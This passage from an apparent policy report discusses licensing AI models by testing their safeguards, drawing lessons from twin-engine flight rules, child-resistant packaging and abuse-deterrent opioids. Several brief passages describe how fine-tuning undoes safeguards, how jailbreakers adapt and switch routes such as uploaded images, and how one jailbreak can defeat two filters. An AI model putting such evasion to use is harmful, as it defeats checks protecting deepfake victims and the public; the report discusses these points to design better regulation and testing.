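Williams and colleagues favour holding the original developers responsible first, because they usually have the money and expertise to reduce risks. Their main worries are that developers would become too restrictive and that, if a developer's safeguards failed, a regulator would have no direct power over the person who modified the model. The developer's duty also needs a limit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A regulator could require Northam to test Tern before release by retraining it with a stated budget, and hold Northam responsible for what that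 test should have revealed, but not for the actions of someone who spent a hundred times as much.

Developers can also set conditions through their licences. Orrick suggests contracts in which modifiers report their changes, allow audits and repay any fines they cause. Such terms can work between companies, but an anonymous hobbyist will ignore them. They also conflict with open-source practice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that standard open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache, cannot restrict what people use a model for. The Commission's guidelines, however, let developers add reasonable safety restrictions without losing the AI Act's open-source exemptions.

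Requiring fresh approval for every modified copy would overwhelm a regulator. Even if only 1% of the models on Hugging Face needed approval, the regulator would receive 29,000 applications, about 23 times the number of full filings China had completed by the end of October 2026. Many small developers who modify models also lack the information about the original model that they would need to assess their changes.

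A lighter rule could let a modified copy inherit the original approval if it passed the same safeguard test. The host could run a secret automated version of the test when someone uploads the copy. A copy that failed would need its own approval before the host could offer it to the public. Most harmless changes would not need a separate approval under this rule, but an automated test would miss some dangerous ones. The regulator would also have to exempt safety researchers, who sometimes need models that don't refuse requests.

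Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied marketplaces for AI models, describe moderating models as a difficult policy problem. Removing a model from one host often moves it to another. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitated real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A duty on hosts therefore has to cover all the large ones. It should also require them to look for problems themselves. Hugging Face removed some models only after journalists sent it links to them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

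Leaving all legal responsibility with users would protect open development best, and criminal law is still needed for people who make or share the images. But it would abandon conditional permission, since nobody would have to show that a modified copy's safeguards worked before releasing it to the public. Governments can also make some tools illegal in themselves. Williams and colleagues cite the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, which included an offence for AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Such an offence can apply to people who modify models, however much computing power they use, but it works only for models with a clearly criminal purpose.

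Compensation law can fill part of the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that businesses deploying modified models can face product liability under the EU's revised directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for humiliation alone. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the victim might recover money from Glimpse's owner but not from the hobbyist.

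Responsibility should therefore depend on what each party controls. Northam controls the release of Tern, so it should have to show what happens when someone retrains the model cheaply. The platform controls which tools it runs, so it should test them. Glimpse's owner controls the finished product and profits from it, so it should need current evidence that the app's own safeguards work, even if the original model was approved. These rules would not stop someone who already has Tern-X and runs it offline, though the police could still prosecute that person for making or sharing illegal images.

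## Older regimes that license a product by testing its safeguard

Long before anyone proposed this for AI, American regulators let companies sell or operate some risky products only while a safeguard performed well enough. Airlines may fly twin-engine planes far from land if the engines rarely fail. Companies must sell many medicines in packages that few young children can open. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges some opioid painkillers partly by how hard they are to abuse. All three regimes are old enough to show what happened after the regulator gave permission.

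### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

When one engine of a twin-engine plane fails over an ocean, the pilots have to reach an airport on the remaining engine. US rules long kept these planes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed. Airlines wanted to fly farther from airports because direct routes save time and fuel. Regulators let them do so under a regime called ETOPS, short for extended operations.

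The capability here is long flight on two engines. The safeguards are reliable engines, strict maintenance, and equipment for a long diversion, including at least three independent sources of electrical power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges the engines mainly by their in-flight shutdown rate, the number of shutdowns per 1,000 hours the engines run. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), this rate is updated each month to cover the previous 12 months.

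The limits become stricter as planes fly further from an airport. The world-fleet figures below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the airline figures from another part of the same code, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*:

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate for the world fleet | Airline's own rate above which it must review its operations |
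|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with a list of fixes that would bring it down to 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The world fleet includes every plane with the same combination of airframe and engine, even those that never fly far from the coast. The 180-minute limits also apply to some North Pacific flights that are allowed to go up to 207 minutes from an airport.

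A single engine shutdown is rarely a disaster, but the FAA counts shutdowns because they help to predict the much rarer loss of both engines. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, each engine shuts down about once in 50,000 hours, so a twin-engine plane loses one of them about once in 25,000 hours. During a three-hour diversion, the remaining engine has a 3-in-50,000 chance of failing as well. If the failures are independent, a plane flying three hours from an airport would lose both engines about once in 400 million hours. Halving the shutdown rate cuts that risk to a quarter.

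This simplified calculation doesn't hold if one mistake can disable both engines, so the regulations restrict maintenance on both during the same visit. If an airline can't avoid such maintenance, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the work. In either case, someone must test the work afterwards.

#### How a fleet's rate is computed

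The FAA gives the example of an airline with 100 twin-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day. Together, their engines run for 730,000 hours a year. If seven engines shut down in flight that year, the rate is 7 ÷ 730, or just under 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours.

An airline with ten such planes accumulates only 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. That shutdown stays in the average for a year. If the airline's engines were exactly as reliable as the strictest world-fleet limit requires, it would have about a 52% chance of at least one shutdown during the year. This helps explain why the airline's own limit is 0.02 on the longest routes. The airline would need at least two shutdowns in a year to exceed that limit, and the chance of that is about 17%.

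#### How permission grew

The FAA extended permission in steps. In 1977 it let some airlines flying in the Caribbean go up to 75 minutes from an airport. In 1985 it raised the maximum to 120 minutes for flights between the United States and Europe, and in 1988 to 180 minutes. The 2007 rule allowed even longer routes in certain parts of the world.

Under the 1988 guidance, each airline also normally needed 12 months of its own experience with a plane before flying 120-minute routes, and another 12 months on those routes before moving to 180 minutes. The plane and engine needed a separate approval, normally after the world fleet had accumulated 250,000 engine-hours. Both requirements still exist in some form, and an airline must still show that it can achieve the required rate.

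A record of 250,000 hours leaves uncertainty about an engine's true shutdown rate. By the 3/n rule, even an engine with no shutdowns in that time could have a true rate of 0.012 per 1,000 hours, which is above the strictest limit. An engine with a true rate of 0.03 would have about a 24% chance of meeting the 0.02 limit by luck. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to investigate the shutdowns and, where possible, show that its fixes will prevent them from happening again.

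A manufacturer can get approval without a service record through Early ETOPS, which the FAA introduced for the Boeing 777. It must show that it has removed the flaws that caused trouble in its earlier planes, then test the new plane on flights with maximum-length diversions. After approval, it must track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours.

#### What happens when the rate is too high

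An airline must report each unplanned shutdown within 96 hours. If its shutdown rate exceeds the limit, it has 30 days to send the FAA a report on its investigation and any necessary fixes.

The FAA has promised not to revoke an airline's permission solely because of a high shutdown rate. If further shutdowns suggest that the fixes aren't working, the FAA investigates. If it finds a common cause or a systemic problem, it may shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw permission until the airline has corrected the fault. When the rate is high across the world fleet, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and can order changes or withdraw the plane's approval.

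Airlines and regulators have argued about what counts as an engine shutdown. An engine that restarts automatically doesn't count, nor does one that keeps running without producing enough thrust. An engine that a pilot briefly switches off and on does count, even if it then runs normally. AI regulators would have similar arguments about whether a partial or inaccurate answer counts as a safeguard failure.

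The regime seems to have worked. FAA officials wrote that before 1985 they had considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, and that rates had since improved to 0.01 or lower. Over the same period, extended flights by twin-engine planes grew from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day. The FAA was judging its own programme, and engines might have improved anyway. But the rule gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to find and fix the cause of each failure, which probably explains some of the improvement.

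### Child-resistant packaging

Pills that help an adult can kill a toddler, so Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the act, now requires child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of medicines and household products, according to its report *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972-2018*.

The law allows a package to pass even if some children can open it. According to the CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of tested children must fail to open the package within five minutes, and at least 80% must fail within ten. At least 90% of older adults must be able to open it and close it again. Packs that hold each dose separately, such as blister packs, only have to meet the 80% threshold for children.

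#### The panel tests

The test in the Code of Federal Regulations uses 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, seated in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. Each child gets a closed package and five minutes to open it. The tester then opens another package in front of them, without explaining how, and gives them five more minutes. The tester also tells children who haven't tried using their teeth that they can.

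If the result is unclear, the testers add another 50 children, up to a total of 200. The package has to pass at both time limits:

| Children tested so far | Openings in the first 5 minutes: pass | Fail | Openings in the full 10 minutes: pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 35 or more |
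| 200 | 19–30 | 31 or more | 26–40 | 41 or more |

A package passes after the first 50 children if no more than five of them (10%) open it within ten minutes. This threshold is stricter than the overall limit of 20% to allow for luck in a small sample. A package that 20% of all children could open would have less than a 5% chance of passing at this stage. The threshold rises as more children are tested, reaching 20% at 200 children. Very good and very bad packages therefore need only 50 children, while doubtful ones are tested on more. China's refusal test, by contrast, uses the same minimum of 300 questions for every model.

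A child's test of a blister pack counts as a failure if the child gets into as many doses as could seriously injure a 25-pound child, or more than eight, whichever is lower. A package must also keep working after the number of openings and closings expected in normal use.

The adult test uses 100 people aged 50 to 70, half of them at least 60. Each has five minutes to open and close one package by following the printed instructions, then one minute to do the same with an identical package. The adults were aged 18 to 45 until the CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) changed the rule. The older panel made packages that frustrated many customers less likely to pass. The EPA, the federal pesticide regulator, agreed with the CPSC that more people would buy and properly use packages that were easier to open. The adult test serves the same purpose as a limit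 on how often an AI refuses legitimate requests, since it is based on the idea that a safeguard can fail because legitimate users stop using it.

Some households can opt out. For many products, a manufacturer may sell one size in ordinary packaging labelled for homes without young children, and a pharmacist may use an ordinary cap if the patient asks for one.

The CPSC doesn't approve each package before sale, so this is a condition on sale rather than a licence in the strict sense. Companies must send it samples, but the regulations only recommend that they submit their test results. If a package that must meet the standard fails it, the company can't lawfully sell the product in it, and the CPSC can seek a recall.

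#### Deaths prevented and parents' caution

Deaths of children under five from the regulated products fell from 216 in 1972 to an average of about 24 a year between 2016 and 2018. Packaging did not cause all of this decline, because emergency treatment also improved and families changed which medicines they kept at home.

In a 1996 study, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, estimated that child-resistant packaging for oral prescription medicines had prevented about 460 child deaths from 1974 to 1992, a reduction of up to 45%. The estimate allows for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the total at about 700 when aspirin is included.

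The economist Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), which found no clear evidence that the CPSC's actions had significantly improved safety. Viscusi's research on medicines found that safety caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings. It also found that poisonings from painkillers in general rose after 1972, including those from products that were not yet required to have the caps. Viscusi put the increase at about 3,500 poisonings a year.

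Viscusi had two explanations. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others trusted "childproof" bottles and became less careful about where they kept medicines, including those in ordinary bottles, so a safeguard can cause harm through products that don't have it.

Rodgers and Viscusi could both be right, since one counted deaths and the other poisonings. If a cap slows a child down, an adult may arrive when the child has swallowed two tablets instead of 20. That still counts as a poisoning, but the child is much less likely to die. The review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* describes child-resistant containers as mainly a way to delay children, and reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve medicines in compliant packages.

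Rodgers had the better evidence on deaths, with almost two decades of data and a more direct measure of the harm that matters most. But Rodgers worked for the agency whose rule was under study, which calls for some caution. Viscusi's evidence that parents became less careful is more indirect, because it comes from patterns in the poisoning figures rather than from observing parents.

Packaging rules also can't reach products sold illegally, such as illicit fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that dealers don't sell in child-resistant bottles. In 2022, 98 children under five died from poisoning, 66% more than the year before, according to figures that the CPSC (2024) published and later revised. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, Feldman (2024) noted that deaths from narcotics had more than tripled since 2019 and blamed fentanyl.

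### Abuse-deterrent opioids

Some opioid tablets release a large dose slowly over about 12 hours. This helps patients with constant pain, but someone who crushes the tablet can snort or inject the whole dose at once. To prevent this, some manufacturers make tablets that are hard to crush or that turn into a thick gel when wet. Others add a second drug that blocks the opioid if someone tampers with the tablet.

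The FDA has not set a numerical threshold. It asks whether the product can be expected to deter abuse meaningfully, even if it can't prevent it completely. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*, a guidance document from 2015 that isn't legally binding, recommends four categories of evidence:

| Category | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory tests | Crush, grind, heat and dissolve the tablets, using tools and solvents that people can easily get | How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguard |
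| 2. Drug levels in the body | Give volunteers intact and altered tablets and measure the drug in their blood | Whether tampering still produces a fast, high dose |
| 3. Appeal to drug users | Have experienced recreational users rate how much they like each version, without knowing which one they took | Whether people would still want the altered drug |
| 4. Use after launch | Compare abuse, overdoses and deaths with what would have happened without the safeguard | Whether abuse falls in practice |

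The first three categories can support approval and a label statement that the product should deter certain kinds of abuse, but only the fourth shows whether it does. In AI, expert red-teaming resembles the laboratory tests, and developers have little like the fourth category.

#### OxyContin, generics and Opana ER

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, its widely abused version of the opioid oxycodone, with a tablet that was harder to crush and inject. In April 2013 the FDA let Purdue describe these properties on the label. It also decided that the original's risks now outweighed its benefits, and refused to approve generic copies. The EU's requirement that safeguards match the state of the art could similarly make a previously acceptable AI system unacceptable once a better safeguard exists.

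A generic version of an abuse-deterrent opioid must be "no less abuse deterrent" than the original by every likely route, including swallowing, snorting and injecting. Otherwise, a generic that was harder to snort but easier to inject could push people towards a more dangerous form of abuse. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*, from RAPS, the professional society for people who work in drug regulation, describes the FDA's final guidance on how manufacturers should show that a generic meets this standard.

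Something similar had already happened with Opana ER, a slow-release version of the opioid oxymorphone. Its maker, Endo, introduced a crush-resistant tablet in 2012. The next year the FDA left the tablet on sale but refused to let Endo call it abuse-deterrent, partly because people could still prepare it for injection and early data suggested that a growing share of its abusers were doing so.

In 2015, people who shared needles to inject oxymorphone spread HIV through a rural Indiana county, infecting more than 180 people. In March 2017, the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. That June, the FDA asked the drug's maker, Endo, to withdraw it, and Endo agreed in July. It was the first time the FDA had made such a request for an opioid because of the consequences of abuse.

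The safeguard made one route of abuse harder and may have made a worse one more common. The FDA took four years after the first warning signs to request the product's withdrawal. It could legally have begun formal proceedings if Endo had refused, but no published threshold determined when it had to act.

#### The move to heroin

Reformulating OxyContin made the tablets harder to abuse. In 2020 most members of an FDA advisory panel accepted that the change had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but were not persuaded that it had reduced overdoses. One likely reason is that many people switched to other drugs.

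Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, looked for this switch in state death records. Purdue changed the tablets everywhere at once, so no state was left unaffected for comparison. But OxyContin misuse before 2010 was much more common in some states than in others, and the change should have had the largest effect where misuse was highest. The researchers therefore compared how heroin deaths changed after 2010 in states with high and low initial misuse.

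Suppose heroin deaths rose by four per 100,000 people in a state where OxyContin misuse had been common, and by one in a state where it had been rare. Cheaper heroin nationwide could explain an increase of one in each state. The method attributes the other three to the reformulation, provided that nothing else made the increases differ.

Heroin deaths rose most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, starting soon after the reformulation. Misuse of other painkillers did not predict the same pattern, which makes a general difference between the states a less likely explanation. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the reformulation could account for as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths after 2010. They found less evidence that it had reduced opioid deaths overall.

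Evans, Lieber and Power reached a similar conclusion by a partly different method in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They looked for sudden changes in national trends and found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented, one more person died from heroin.

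The main dispute is over how much of the increase the reformulation caused. In 2016 Wilson Compton and colleagues, who worked for US health agencies, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that heroin use had started to rise before most of the restrictions on prescription opioids. They thought the main cause was that heroin had become cheaper, purer and easier to get. Florida was also closing clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone at about the time of the reformulation.

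These objections weaken the 80% estimate more than they weaken the finding that people switched. A general fall in the price of heroin would not by itself explain why deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Traffickers could have targeted those states for other reasons, but given the timing, the reformulation probably caused at least a large part of the difference.

It is also unclear how long a fair comparison should run. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new tablet might still bring benefits later, because fewer people would start abusing OxyContin. Later evidence is discouraging. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation had made illegal drug markets grow and change. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 also had larger increases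 in fentanyl deaths later.

#### When displacement cancels the benefit

A safeguard can work exactly as designed and still do more harm than good if it drives people to something worse. Suppose it stops M people from misusing a product, each of whom faced a yearly risk h of dying. If a share d of them switch to a substitute that is r times as dangerous, the number of deaths prevented each year is:

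M × h × (1 − d × r)

Suppose the safeguard stops 1,000 people from using a drug that gave each of them a 1% chance of dying per year. If they all gave up drugs, it would prevent ten deaths a year. But if 400 of them switched to a drug three times as deadly, 12 would die, and the safeguard would add two deaths a year. The safeguard does net harm whenever the fraction who switch, multiplied by how many times as deadly the new drug is, exceeds one. This calculation leaves out people who never start because the product has become less attractive, so it understates the long-term benefit if there are many of them.

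A laboratory test can estimate M by showing how many people the safeguard would stop, but it provides no information about d or r. None of the FDA's first three categories of evidence could have revealed that OxyContin's users would turn to heroin.

### How closely these cases match AI

The three regimes differ in ways that matter for AI:

| | Engines | Child-resistant packages | Abuse-deterrent opioids | AI safeguards |
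|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the threat adapt? | No | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| How stable is the product? | An engine type serves for decades | The same cap can stay in use for years | The same tablet can stay on sale for years | Models and filters can change within weeks |
| Who can count the failures? | Pilots and airlines | Testers, and doctors who treat poisoned children | Researchers, from surveys and death records | Often nobody |

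Of the three regimes, the one for opioids is the closest to AI, and unfortunately it has the worst record. People who abuse opioids plan: they share methods for defeating tablets, change how they take a drug and move to another supplier. People who jailbreak AI models also plan and adapt, as the difference between fixed tests and tests with adaptive attackers shows. Engines don't adapt to tests, so last year's shutdown rate is a good guide to this year's. Four-year-olds try things at random and copy what they see, but they don't plan or share methods widely.

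The opioid case suggests that an AI regulator should test every likely route of misuse after a safeguard changes. A new filter might block typed requests for fake nudes but miss requests hidden in uploaded images. If the developer retested only typed requests, its score would improve even if users had switched to uploading images.

Regulators would also need to find out where blocked users go. If a commercial image generator refuses a request, the user can often switch to an open-weight one that is just as good, so r may be close to one for sexual deepfakes. It is probably lower for biological weapons, as long as the best open models are less capable. But r could exceed one if people move from a service that monitors users and reports threats to a model that runs privately at home. Nobody seems to have measured d for AI. Researchers could try copying Alpert and colleagues' method, for example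 comparing countries where people relied heavily on a service before it tightened its filters with countries where few people used it.

A developer could make that research much easier by introducing a new filter in a few randomly chosen regions first. If reports of fake nudes fell there but not elsewhere, the filter would probably be the cause. Staggering the rollout this way would be wrong for a safeguard against mass killing, because the developer would knowingly leave other regions exposed, and determined attackers could disguise their location.

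Child-resistant packaging resembles the AI threat less closely, but its regulations are a good model for writing the test. They specify which children try to open the package, how long they have and what help they get. They also set one limit on the share of children who may open it unaided and another on the share who may open it after seeing someone do it. An AI rule could similarly set one limit for testers who start from nothing and another for testers who receive every published jailbreak. The permitted failure rates would have to be far lower for serious harms. A package that one child in five can open still helps because a parent may be nearby to step in, but there may be nobody to stop someone who has persuaded a chatbot to help with a weapon.

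Viscusi's finding about parents may also have a counterpart in AI, because a business that builds on an approved model, like the owner of the invented app Glimpse, may become less careful about its own product.

ETOPS depends on a stable product more than the other two regimes do. The FAA's example fleet of 100 planes would take about four months to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, and the record would stay useful for years. An AI developer may replace its model or change its filters before it has four months of data. Early ETOPS is therefore the better precedent. A regulator could approve a new model if it passed demanding tests and the developer proved it had fixed its earlier models' known flaws, then require close reporting during the first months of use. Like an airline that starts with 120 minutes, the developer could begin with a limited group of users or functions and get broader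 permission as the record grew.

The other obstacle is that a developer may never learn that its safeguards have failed, whereas pilots notice when an engine stops. The FAA's method could partly solve this, because it estimates the risk of losing both engines by counting single-engine shutdowns. A developer with two filters could count how often one misses a harmful request that the other catches. If each filter misses one request in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss about one in 10,000. But a good jailbreak may fool both filters for the same reason, so the true figure could be as high as one in 100. Airlines reduce this problem by having different technicians work on each engine. AI developers could have separate teams build the two filters from different training data, then have red-teamers check how often one attack defeats both.
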